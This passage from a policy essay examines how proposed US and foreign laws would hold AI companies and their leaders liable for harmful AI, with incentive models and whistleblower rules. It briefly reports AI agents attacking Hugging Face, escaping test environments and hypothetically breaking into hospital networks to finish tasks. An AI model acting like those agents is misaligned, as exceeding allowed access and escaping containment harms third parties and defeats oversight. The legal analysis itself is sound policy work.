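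葉 reports that Murphy has said executives could go to jail. But the bill makes operators and developers liable, and at a large laboratory the company would normally be both. To convict a chief executive, a prosecutor would have to show that she was an operator or developer herself, or that she helped the company commit the offence. Liability for helping usually requires that she intended the crime to take place, and it is difficult to intend for a company to be careless. If the sponsors want executives to be liable for weak safeguards, the bill should name executives.

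Supporters argue that civil and criminal liability would give companies more reason to prevent attacks, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Hawley compared AI agents to any other product whose maker pays if reckless design shuts down a hospital's emergency room. Most of his fellow Republicans on the subcommittee worried more about falling behind China, Roll Call reported. Bailey was unsure that amending hacking law for AI agents would help, because that law is supposed to apply to all technologies alike.

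### Banning superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a much broader law with much heavier penalties. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a permanent ban on AI systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Companies would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, according to Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

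Anyone who violates or tries to violate the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years. A company could face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty, which MeriTalk explains as a legal action that forces it to dissolve and give up its charter. The bill covers "any person or entity", so a prosecutor could charge a chief executive without first convicting the company. The summary doesn't specify a required state of mind, but because the possible sentence is so long, American courts would almost certainly require proof that the defendant knew the facts that made the system illegal.

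An evaluation result could supply that proof. The ban depends on what a system can do, so a report that a model could plan and carry out the overthrow of a government would be evidence of the offence even if the model was never released. A leader who read the report and continued development could be guilty even if nobody was hurt. The evaluation result in the hypothetical release is less clear evidence, because a model can help someone make a pathogen without being superintelligent. During the pause, however, a prosecutor could charge the leader in that hypothetical with developing an advanced model, whatever its test results.

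American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for an ordinary person to follow, and the definition might not survive such a challenge. It covers systems that someone could "easily" modify to match human performance across "a broad range" of tasks, and a prosecutor could argue that the leading models already qualify. A chief executive would then have no reliable way to know which of her models were legal.

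The sponsors argue that they are holding companies to their own promises. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, points out that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic have all said they would stop or pause development if they could not make it safe. Casar complained that cutting-edge AI is "less regulated than the average food truck". Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a researcher in OpenAI's safety group, Cappelletti reported. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, by contrast, argues that the safest course is to distribute superintelligence widely, in remarks quoted by Gizmodo. Cappelletti thought the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

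### Florida's proposal and the Senate draft

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, said in September that he would push for criminal penalties for technology companies whose AI products aid or abet crimes, according to the News Service of Florida's *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026). The usual requirement of intent would not work, because a chatbot that advises a gunman has no legally recognised intention and the company that made it does not want the shooting. The legislature would therefore have to define the offence so that it requires a different state of mind from the company.

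The law's reach would depend on that choice. If the state had to prove recklessness, a bad test report would be strong evidence. If it had to prove nothing about the company's state of mind, a company might be guilty because a burglar had asked its AI how locks work. Either way, an ignored test result would not be enough, because somebody has to commit or attempt a crime. Uthmeier's proposal also targets companies, so the legislature would have to add a rule if it wanted to cover executives.

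In the US Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would impose a duty of care on developers of the most advanced models. Stan (2026), summarising Reuters' reporting in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, writes that companies would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill's text was not yet public in mid-September, and the negotiators were still discussing how much power to give the government.

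A duty of care normally requires reasonable care, so a company could breach it without knowing of any particular danger. As reported, the duty falls on developers, and a leader would risk liability mainly by defying an order. If the government blocked a release and she went ahead, she would knowingly cause the company to break the law, which Delaware's courts treat as disloyal. Klobuchar wants developers to work with government experts on testing, which would make it harder for a chief executive to keep a bad result inside the company.

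But the draft would override state AI laws, which could reduce leaders' liability. California's SB 53 gives shareholders their best argument that violating a safety framework is illegal and not just a bad business decision. If Congress replaced it with a general duty to take care, shareholders would find it harder to prove that a leader knew she was breaking the law, because she could usually say she thought the precautions were reasonable.

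The White House has preferred voluntary promises. Roll Call reported that AI executives signed a commitment to certain safety values on 29 September after meeting President Trump, who called it "morally binding". A court could not punish anyone merely for breaking the commitment, but a lawyer might use it as evidence, much like a company's safety framework.

### Easier lawsuits, and an attempt to limit them

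Other bills would help injured people sue without changing criminal law. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* describes a 2025 bill by Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin that would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue when they cause harm. Its sponsors say this would lead companies to make safety a priority in design. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that Hawley's bills would set back American AI and the economy. In October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). An injured person would still have little reason to name an executive as a defendant in a product claim.

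Illinois considered limiting liability instead. Under SB 3444, a developer of a frontier model that published safety and transparency reports would not have been liable for "critical harms", such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or $1 billion in property damage, unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. SB 3444 has not become law, and the bill on frontier developers that Illinois enacted in July was the audit law, SB 315.

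SB 3444 would have limited companies' liability by requiring proof of conscious disregard. Under ordinary negligence law, the victims of a biological attack could win by proving that the developer should have known its safeguards were too weak. Under SB 3444, they would have had to prove that the developer knew of the risk, even to recover compensation. This protection would have been most valuable to a company where warnings never reached anyone senior. A company could have lost the protection if its chief executive overrode a written warning.

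### Failure to prevent harm

Slabe, a research fellow at ERA Cambridge and formerly a lawyer and policy advisor in Australia, wants a criminal offence that does not require proof of a guilty mind. He adapts a 2023 British law that makes a large organisation guilty if someone acting for it commits fraud intending to benefit it, unless the organisation proves it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. Prosecutors do not have to show that any director knew about the fraud.

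In Slabe's version, the prosecutor must prove that an AI system's conduct caused harm above a threshold set in the statute, but not that the AI knew or intended anything. The prosecutor must also prove that the company developed and deployed the system, and internal use counts as deployment. The court then convicts unless the company proves that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent the AI from causing such harm or materially helping someone else to cause it.

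The July attack on Hugging Face is a useful test of the proposed offence. According to Slabe, an investigation by METR and Redwood Research found that about 700 agents took part. A prosecutor could easily show that OpenAI had developed the models and was running them, but would also have to show that the damage exceeded the threshold. OpenAI would then have to defend its precautions. It could cite the isolated test environment, and the prosecutor would respond by citing the disabled safeguards and unused monitoring.

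Making the company prove that its precautions were reasonable could change the verdict. Suppose the jury thinks there is a 40% chance that they were. Under Slabe's rule the company is guilty, because it had to show that its precautions were more likely than not reasonable. If the prosecutor had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that they were unreasonable, the company would be acquitted. Slabe argues that the company should bear this burden because it has the evidence. In the United States, defendants would argue that the rule violates the constitutional requirement that the state prove every element of a crime. The Supreme Court has let legislatures make defendants prove some defences, but Slabe calls his offence negligence "in substance", which would help a defendant argue that carelessness is really an element of the crime.

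Slabe also explains why lawsuits are not enough. Hugging Face did not sue OpenAI and instead partnered with it to repair the damage, which made commercial sense for a smaller company. A prosecutor can bring a case even if the victim does not sue. A conviction also publicly condemns the company, and a judge can order it to withdraw a model or build a compliance programme under supervision.

Some scholars would go further and remove the defence. Gabriel Weil argues for strict liability in civil cases, so that developers pay for the damage however careful they were, and Ohm also urged Congress to adopt strict liability. Slabe has some sympathy with strict liability where the aim is compensation, but he rejects it for a serious crime because convicting a company that had done everything right would weaken the condemnation and discourage useful work. He expects few convictions and hopes that the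 offence would mainly change industry practice. An AI company might still worry that jurors who have just heard about a disaster will rarely find its precautions reasonable.

### Treating the AI as an employee

American law makes a company guilty of crimes its employees commit on its behalf, and Diamantis would extend this rule to AI. If a company controls an AI system and benefits from what it does, the system's conduct would count as the company's, and prosecutors could charge the company with existing crimes such as hacking and fraud. Most crimes also require a state of mind, which courts would infer from patterns of harmful conduct. If a company's AI agents repeatedly broke into other networks to finish their tasks, a court might infer that the company intended the intrusions.

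Slabe calls this an elegant repair but objects that such a pattern could be hard and expensive to prove, and that the quality of the company's safeguards would not affect its guilt. The second objection is fair as far as the verdict is concerned, but federal prosecutors and judges consider a company's compliance efforts when they decide on charges and sentences.

The two proposals can lead to opposite results. If a careful company's agents still broke into a series of hospital networks, the company could be guilty of hacking under Diamantis's rule, but under Slabe's it would be acquitted if it proved that its precautions were reasonable. If a careless company's agent deleted a hospital's records while doing a task it had permission to do, the deletion may not match any existing crime. Diamantis's rule might then not help the prosecutor, but Slabe's offence would cover the deletion if the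 harm was serious enough.

Diamantis's and Slabe's proposals also differ when a customer misuses a model. If someone uses it to make a pathogen, the developer can say that the customer was in control and that it gained nothing from the attack beyond a subscription fee. Diamantis's rule fits this case poorly. Slabe's covers AI that materially assists harm, so it would apply to the developer if the case met the statute's threshold.

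### From the company to its leaders

Slabe and Diamantis start with the company to avoid having to find one guilty person. Different teams may handle the training, safeguards and release, and no employee needs to have intended the harm. The company controls the whole system and earns the money from it. Slabe argues that convicting the company still affects its shareholders' investments and its officers' careers and reputations. But a chief executive who has already left and sold her shares might lose very little.

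A legislature could add a clause to either proposal like section 37 of the British safety law, which makes a director guilty if the company's offence involved her consent, connivance or neglect. Britain chose not to do this for the offence of failing to prevent bribery, though the Bribery Act 2010 makes senior officers liable for the company's other bribery offences if they consented or connived. Australia has been more willing to hold individuals liable. Slabe worked there on workplace manslaughter laws under which officers can go to prison for up to 25 years if negligence causes a worker's death.

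The wording of the clause would decide which of the two standards applied to leaders. If it covered only consent and connivance, it would reach a chief executive who read the memo and overrode it, but probably not one whose company had no channel for warnings. If it also covered neglect, it could reach both. In either case, the prosecutor should have to prove the leader's own fault. The company has the records it needs to defend its precautions, but a former executive may not, so it would be unfair to make her prove that the precautions were reasonable.

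Even without such a clause, a conviction could help shareholders sue. It would show that the company had failed to prove its precautions were reasonable, and the fines and lost business would give the company a loss to recover. But a Delaware court would still require shareholders to show bad faith, and a company can fail to prove that it was careful even if its leaders tried to be careful.

### An ignored result without any harm

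If a chief executive overrides an internal safety warning and releases a model that nobody ever misuses, Slabe's offence would not apply, because it requires harm. Diamantis's rule would not apply unless the AI itself had done something criminal. The Hawley-Murphy bill would let prosecutors charge attempts and conspiracies as well as completed hacks, according to 葉. However, attempt and conspiracy normally require an intention to commit the crime. A leader could therefore take the same risk many times and face these charges only if a release led to harm or a crime.

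The GUARD Act, Sen. Josh Hawley's bill to protect children from chatbots, comes closest of the widely supported bills to covering an ignored warning. The text reproduced by Bill Sponsor would make it unlawful to design, develop or offer a chatbot "knowing or with reckless disregard for the fact" that it poses a risk of drawing minors into sexual conduct. The offence is complete when the company offers the chatbot, even if no child uses it. *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, 2026) reports that the Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously in April, and describes the criminal penalties as falling on companies.

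A legislature could write the same kind of offence for biological weapons or hacking and apply it expressly to officers. It would need to define the risk much more precisely, because almost any capable model poses some risk of helping a criminal. The statute would have to specify how much help is too much and which safeguards make a release acceptable. A chief executive who overrode the memo could then be guilty on the day of the release. The offence would still not reach a chief executive who honestly believed a reassuring expert, or who did not know of the risk because the company had no channel for warnings to reach her.

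The AI Kill Switch Act would let the government restrict dangerous AI models regardless of what company leaders knew. The bill, by Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order large AI companies to slow, suspend or shut down a model that poses an unacceptable risk (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Companies would have to keep the technical ability to do so and report serious safety incidents. Violations could cost up to $20 million a day, according to Katie Couric Media's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI "Kill Switch" Bill After OpenAI Security Scare*. At that rate, releasing a model six weeks early in defiance of an order could cost the company $840 million. The chief executive would not personally owe the penalty, but shareholders could ask a Delaware court to make her repay it if she had knowingly defied the order.

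## How each standard affects testing, record-keeping and escalation

Most of these proposals rely on the threat of punishment to make leaders more careful. But if the law punishes a leader only for releasing a model that she knows is dangerous, she can avoid punishment either by finding out about the danger and holding the model back or by choosing not to find out.

### An executive decides whether to test

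Suppose an executive can order a dangerous-capability evaluation before a release. Releasing on time is worth 10 to her, counting pay, reputation and everything else she cares about, and delay is worth 0. She thinks there is a 20% chance that the model is dangerous. If the company releases a dangerous model, there is a 10% chance that it causes harm. The evaluation always shows correctly whether the model is dangerous, and running it is as bad for her as losing 0.5. If a court holds her liable for the harm, the penalty is as bad for her as losing 300.

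Under a law that punishes only knowing release, if she skips the test, she cannot know that the model is dangerous, so she releases it and gets 10. If she tests, there is an 80% chance that the model is safe and she gets 10. If it is dangerous, she delays and gets 0, because releasing it would mean a 10% risk of losing 300, an average loss of 30. Testing therefore gives her 8 on average, or 7.5 after subtracting the 0.5 for the test. She skips the test, and the release has a 2% chance of causing harm, the same as without the law.

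The law may even discourage testing that she would otherwise do. Without the penalty, testing would leave her only 0.5 worse off, because she could release the model whatever the result. With the penalty, it leaves her 2.5 worse off, mostly because a bad result would force her to delay. If testing also reassured customers, and this was worth 1 to her, she would test only if the law did not punish knowing release. Under the penalty, her staff would therefore lose results they could have used to improve the safeguards.

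Now suppose the law also punishes the leader when a model she failed to test causes harm. Skipping the test then carries a 2% risk of losing 300, or 6 on average, which lowers the value of skipping from 10 to 4. Testing is still worth 7.5, so she tests the model and delays it if it is dangerous.

Her choice depends on how heavy the penalty feels to her. Skipping the test is the better choice whenever the penalty feels smaller than 125, because 2% of it is then less than 2.5. If insurance covered 60% of a civil penalty of 300, she would feel only 120 of it and would skip the test again. Insurance can't cover a prison sentence, but she may doubt that a prosecutor would win. If she put the chance of conviction at 40%, a criminal penalty of 300 would also feel like 120, and she would still skip the test.

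Courts could instead keep the narrower law and rely on wilful blindness, which treats an executive who deliberately avoided a test as if she had known the result. This would lead her to test only if prosecutors could prove wilful blindness in more than about 42% of the cases in which an untested model caused harm (2.5 divided by 6). They would probably fall far short, because wilful blindness requires her to have believed that the fact she avoided learning was highly probable, and she put the chance at only 20%.

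| Law | Skip the test and release | Test, and delay if dangerous | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishes only knowing release | 10 | 7.5 | Skip |
| Also punishes failure to test | 4 | 7.5 | Test |
| Also punishes failure to test, but the penalty feels like 120 | 7.6 | 7.5 | Skip |
| Punishes only knowing release; prosecutors prove wilful blindness in 30% of cases | 8.2 | 7.5 | Skip |
| Punishes only knowing release; prosecutors prove wilful blindness in 60% of cases | 6.4 | 7.5 | Test |

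All these numbers are invented, and companies have other reasons to test, including conscience. The direction of the effects matters more than their size.

### Imperfect tests and other ways to change her choice

False alarms make testing less attractive, because they delay safe models. If the test catches 90% of dangerous models but also flags 20% of safe ones, it flags 34% of all models. Testing is then worth only 6.1, even if the law never punishes her after a clean result. She would choose to test only if the penalty exceeded 195, instead of 125.

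A law that punishes failure to test also gives her a reason to choose an easy test. Suppose an easy test costs her the same 0.5 and has no false alarms, but misses half of the dangerous models. It forces a delay only 10% of the time, so it is worth 8.5 to her, compared with 7.5 for the perfect test. She will choose it if a court cannot tell the two apart. If the court can, and punishes her for harm that a proper test would have prevented, the easy test is worth only 5.5 and she will choose the perfect one. Courts would therefore need expert evidence about how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities, which even specialists find difficult to judge.

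A legislature could also make the penalty smaller and more certain. If an inspector checked every release for a missing test, a fine worth slightly more than 2.5 to the executive would be enough, because she would be fined whether or not harm followed. Reducing the loss from a delay would also lower the penalty needed. If a six-week delay reduced the value of the release from 10 to 8 instead of 0, testing would be worth 9.1, and any penalty above 45 would make her test even without the inspections.

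The simplest change is to take the decision about testing away from the company leader. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a draft called the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the company used or released them. The White House has separately set a deadline of 31 December for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors. Once somebody else runs the test and gives her the result, a conscious-disregard standard works well in the example: releasing a dangerous model would leave her 20 worse off on average, so she delays. The standard's weakness is that the result has to reach her first.

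### What staff write down and send up

Executives seldom run tests themselves, so what they learn depends on the choices of people like the head of safety in the hypothetical case. She asked in writing for a delay, but she could have telephoned, asked the company's lawyers to handle it, written something milder, or said nothing.

Under a conscious-disregard standard, a chief executive who fears liability will prefer telephone calls to memos, because a call tells her as much but leaves much less evidence of what she knew. She can discourage memos without forbidding them, since staff notice which ones annoy her. The head of safety may prefer memos as proof of having raised the alarm. Under an oversight-failure standard, their interests are closer, because the chief executive also needs documents to show that the company had a working system, as Boeing's directors did when they won in 2026.

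Routing a safety concern through lawyers can hide it. American law generally protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers when the purpose is legal advice. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court applied this privilege to ordinary employees' communications with company lawyers but held that it does not cover the underlying facts. An opponent in a lawsuit could therefore get the test scores, but perhaps not the discussion of what to do about them. Copying a lawyer into an email does not by itself make it privileged, though it may discourage people from asking for it. In a 2024 antitrust ruling against Google, Judge Amit Mehta wrote that the company had trained its employees, rather effectively, not to create "bad" evidence, but he did not sanction the company for it.

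A leader who receives a safety warning has good reasons to consult a lawyer, who can say whether the company's safety framework forbids the release. Under an oversight-failure standard, if she wants to prove that she took the warning seriously, she may have to waive attorney-client privilege and disclose her whole discussion with the lawyer. Under a conscious-disregard standard, she can often do better by keeping the discussion secret and making the prosecutor prove what she knew.

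Softened warnings are harder to deal with. If the head of safety describes alarming results as "mixed", the chief executive is aware of a smaller risk, which helps her against a charge of recklessness. Under a general negligence rule, routinely softening reports in this way would count against the company. Under Delaware's duty of oversight, it mostly would not, as the General Motors case showed.

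An oversight-failure standard can produce too many warnings, because managers who might later have to explain themselves want proof that they passed concerns on. Banking has long had this problem. American banks must report suspicious transactions to the government and can face large fines for missing one, but they lose little by reporting an innocent one. The economist Előd Takáts argued in 2011 that very high fines can make these reports less useful, because banks file so many that investigators cannot tell which cases matter. American financial firms filed about 4.6 million in the 2023 fiscal year. A chief executive who receives 200 safety warnings a month could miss one about biological risks, and the volume would give her a plausible excuse. A company could reduce the problem by defining a few test results that must go to her directly, such as a score above a capability threshold, and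 leaving the rest to a deputy.

### When monitoring increases liability

Companies can face a similar problem even if the law does not require proof of knowledge. *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen, 1994) examines the American rule that makes a company guilty of its employees' crimes however hard it tried to prevent them. Monitoring employees deters some crimes, which reduces the company's fines. But it also produces evidence of the crimes that still happen, which makes the government more likely to discover them. If the added risk of discovery raises fines by more than deterrence reduces them, a company that cares only about money will monitor less.

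For example, suppose employees commit ten offences a year, the government discovers 10% of them, and the fine for each is 10. Without monitoring, the company expects to pay 10 a year. If monitoring prevents four of the offences but raises the discovery rate to 30%, the company expects to pay 18 for the remaining six. A higher fine would widen the gap. If the fine doubled, the company would expect to pay 36 with monitoring and 20 without it.

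Arlen considered several remedies. The law could excuse a company that monitored adequately, reduce its fine, or prevent prosecutors from using what the monitoring found. In this example, the reduction would have to be at least 44% to keep monitoring from increasing the company's fines. Slabe's proposed offence uses the first remedy, since it includes a defence of reasonable precautions.

For AI companies, the size of the effect depends on whether outsiders would learn of the problem anyway. A biological attack would be public knowledge, so destroying or avoiding internal records would do little to hide the harm, although it might hide who was to blame. A breach of a safety framework during internal testing could stay secret for years if no employee recorded it, so strict rules about such breaches give a company the strongest reason to stop looking for them. Arlen wrote about companies, but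 leaders decide how much to spend on monitoring, and a leader who is personally liable for what it finds has the same reason to spend less.

### Experiments on avoiding information

The executive in the example avoids information only because having it increases their legal risk. People also avoid information when no law is involved. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (Spiekermann, 2013) describes a 2007 experiment by Dana, Weber and Kuang in which each participant chose between $6 and $5 for themselves. In the basic version, participants knew that an anonymous stranger would get $1 if they took the $6 and $5 if they took the $5, and 74% took the $5.

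In a second version, there was an even chance that the stranger's payments were reversed, so that taking the $6 was better for both. Participants could click a button to find out for free. Of the 32 people who faced this choice, 44% did not click, and 86% of those took the $6. Among participants who clicked and found that their interests conflicted with the stranger's, only 25% took the $6. Many people who would have been generous if they had known the stranger's payments chose not to find out.

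The finding has held up well. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) combined 14 studies that used versions of this game and found that 1,492 of 3,332 participants, or 45%, stayed ignorant. The rate ranged from 16% to 73% across studies, and some experiments in other settings found no effect. People looked more often when the information was cheaper and less often under time pressure.

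In an earlier experiment by Grossman, far fewer participants stayed ignorant when they had to choose actively whether to look, and fewer still did when they were shown the information unless they refused it. An AI company could copy the second design by sending evaluation results to its chief executive automatically, so that she would have to give an order to stop them. This would also help a prosecutor, because the order would be the deliberate act that federal courts require for wilful blindness.

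These experiments support the basic worry about a conscious-disregard standard, but they do not show how large the effect would be at an AI company. The participants, often students, risked costing a stranger only a few dollars and broke no rule by not looking. An executive has much more to gain from ignorance, but her colleagues know what she avoided, and many lives may be at stake. Grossman and Hua also note that inattention may explain a sizeable share of the ignorance. This matters in court because an executive who forgot to read a report is not wilfully blind.

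### Personal liability in banks and company accounts

Field evidence on whether personal liability changes leaders' behaviour is weaker. *Criminally Bad Management* (Buell, 2017) says that civil liability and pay arrangements have limited effects on managers, which is one reason people look to criminal law. The most direct evidence comes from the British senior managers regime, which assigns named responsibilities to senior bankers, but nearly all of it consists of bankers' own accounts.

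In a Bank of England evaluation (2020), about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime was having a positive effect on individual behaviour. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, surveyed 60 senior managers at 25 banks and concluded that banks had become more cautious about risk. But it found less evidence of change among other staff, Mondaq reported. In interviews for the FCA's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime Banking Stocktake Report*, senior managers could explain what they were accountable for, though some non-executive directors worried that the regime was drawing them into running the business.

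The Senior Managers Regime also had drawbacks. Six months after it began, banks reported less interest in senior jobs and more defensive behaviour by the people who held them, according to Pinsent Masons' *Six months on, Senior Managers Regime has increased interest in individual accountability* (2016). In *Reforming Bank Culture*, Hickman (2023) says the regime is fit for purpose in principle but falls short in practice.

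Banks had an obvious reason to give their regulator good news. These surveys also had no comparison group and did not measure whether bad news reached senior managers sooner. The clearest benefit, that each manager knows what she is responsible for, would probably carry over to an AI company. The finding about other staff is less encouraging, because the people who run evaluations and draft warnings are usually not senior managers.

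The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to certify its financial reports. An officer who certifies a report knowing that it does not comply can go to prison for up to ten years, or up to twenty if the violation is wilful. The penalty follows a conscious-disregard standard, but the Act also requires the officers who sign to set up controls that bring important information to them.

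That summer, regulators had already ordered the heads of 947 large companies to swear to the accuracy of their accounts. The economists Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem found that share prices hardly reacted, whether or not a company certified on time, so investors apparently learned little from the signatures. In a 2008 study, Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys found that companies' use of accounting estimates to manipulate reported profits increased until the Act passed in 2002, then fell significantly. But companies made more use of real business decisions, such as cutting research spending, to reach their targets. These decisions are legal and harder for an auditor to challenge.

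The study cannot isolate the effect of certification, because the Act also changed auditing and the scandals had frightened executives. But it suggests what might happen if an AI company's chief executive had to certify its risk report. She would probably ask each team leader to sign for that team's results, as many companies did with their accounts, which would improve the records. The company might also stay carefully within its thresholds for biology and hacking but take more risk in areas the certificate did not cover. A signature does not guarantee a conviction either. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, the first chief executive charged under the certification rule, persuaded a jury in 2005 that he had not known of a huge accounting fraud, although several of his former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty.

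### Security chiefs after Uber and SolarWinds

Chief security officers resemble an AI company's head of safety more closely than bankers do. Both understand a technical danger, depend on others for money and authority, and may be blamed if something goes wrong. In 2022 a jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a felony. Hackers had taken data about 57 million passengers and drivers, and Uber had paid them $100,000 and had them sign agreements to keep quiet. A judge sentenced Sullivan to three years' probation. In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, accusing them of misleading investors about the company's security. A judge dismissed most of the case in 2024, and the commission dropped the rest in 2025.

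In an early 2024 survey of 1,600 security chiefs in 16 countries, the security company Proofpoint found that 66% worried about personal liability, up from 62% a year earlier, and 72% would not join a company that did not insure its leaders. In another survey that year, by the security company BlackFog, 70% of 400 security leaders in Britain and America said that personal liability cases had worsened their opinion of the job. About a third thought that they would suffer inside the company if they reported failings and might be prosecuted if they did not.

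Both surveys come from companies that sell security products, and they measured worry, so they do not show whether security chiefs now send more warnings upward or keep more to themselves. Sullivan's conviction gives a clearer incentive than the case against Brown, because Sullivan's crime was hiding a breach from the government, and he could have avoided it by reporting the breach. If an AI law also punished concealment, a head of safety would know that she could protect herself by reporting. If it punished her for weak safeguards that she could not fund, she might ask for insurance, write defensive memos or take a different job.

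### Confidential reporting in aviation

Aviation regulators have encouraged reporting by reducing penalties for people who report. In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks before, a United crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake and reported it to their airline. United warned its own pilots, but the TWA crew never heard about it.

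Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots, controllers and other staff, removed the names and shared the lessons. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the US aviation regulator generally does not fine her or suspend her licence for it. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents. Denmark went further in 2001 by making such reports compulsory and protecting the people who file them from punishment. Air traffic controllers there filed about 15 reports in the year before the new system began and 980 in its first year. The dangers of flying had not grown nearly that much, so controllers must have left most problems unreported before.

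A similar system would suit incidents such as an AI agent getting out of its test environment, which happened at more than one organisation in the summer of 2026. Laboratories could warn one another without waiting for a public scandal. The system would help less when a chief executive overrides a warning, because a safety researcher would be reporting her employer's decision, while pilots mostly report their own mistakes. It would also be hard to keep her anonymous if only four people had seen the result. The system could protect her without protecting the leader who ignored her by excluding crimes, as the aviation rule does.

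### Legal protection for people who escalate

An employee who expects to lose her job for escalating a warning may not escalate it, whatever standard applies to her company's leaders. California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who raise concerns. According to the text on FindLaw, these employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, their managers or a colleague with power to investigate. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law's transparency rules or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk.

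Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously, send monthly updates to the person who reported, and share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. A leader accused in a report does not receive it. These duties affect both standards of liability, because a director who receives a report of a dangerous result will find it hard to deny knowing about it, and a company that sends no such reports has broken a specific legal duty. But a quarterly report can arrive too late. In the hypothetical case, the company releases the model two days after the head of safety's memo, so the directors might not read about her concern until the model had been on sale for weeks.

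If the company dismisses an employee after she makes a report, she has to show that the report probably contributed to the decision. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. This higher standard matters because an employer can nearly always find another reason. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated and accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. SB 53's rule on catastrophic risk probably wouldn't cover concerns like hers in any case.

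LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identifies several other gaps. A catastrophic risk must threaten more than 50 people with death or serious injury, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It must also involve a weapon of mass destruction, a crime or cyberattack that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. An employee who fears that a model will help a human hacker shut down hospitals may therefore have to find some other violation to report. The rule on catastrophic risk protects only employees responsible for dealing with critical safety incidents, not contractors or outside evaluators, who do much of the testing. An employee can use the anonymous channel if she acts in good faith, but she has a claim for retaliation only if she also had reasonable cause for her belief. The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for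 retaliating, although the employee can sue for more.

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bipartisan federal bill introduced by the Republican senator Chuck Grassley, would go further. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report, inside the company or to the government, a failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths. The company could not force an employee into private arbitration, and she could take her complaint to a jury if the Labor Department had not decided it within 180 days. If she won, she would get her job back and twice her lost pay.

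Sayidali and colleagues point out that many of the most serious AI risks are not yet illegal, so a law that protects only reports of crimes would miss them. Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* argues that the Act should also cover reports that a company has broken its own internal safety rules. This would help an employee who knows that a required test never took place but cannot yet say how dangerous the model is.

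Even double pay may not be enough for people whose wealth is mostly in company shares. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, although he risked losing nearly $2 million in shares. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, but most employees could not count on that.

### The resignations of autumn 2026

Some employees gave up on changing their companies from inside. Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), he thought the safety work was inadequate to the pressure on it, though he did not call it fake. He said that researchers see the hazards and continue because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. Evan Hubinger,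 who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed that the danger was real. He said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe.

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI a few weeks later. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He blamed the company's culture rather than a missing rule. In an essay quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he argued that OpenAI's habit of learning by trial and error "guarantees periodic failures" and that these failures grow as its systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it keeps improving its safety measures.

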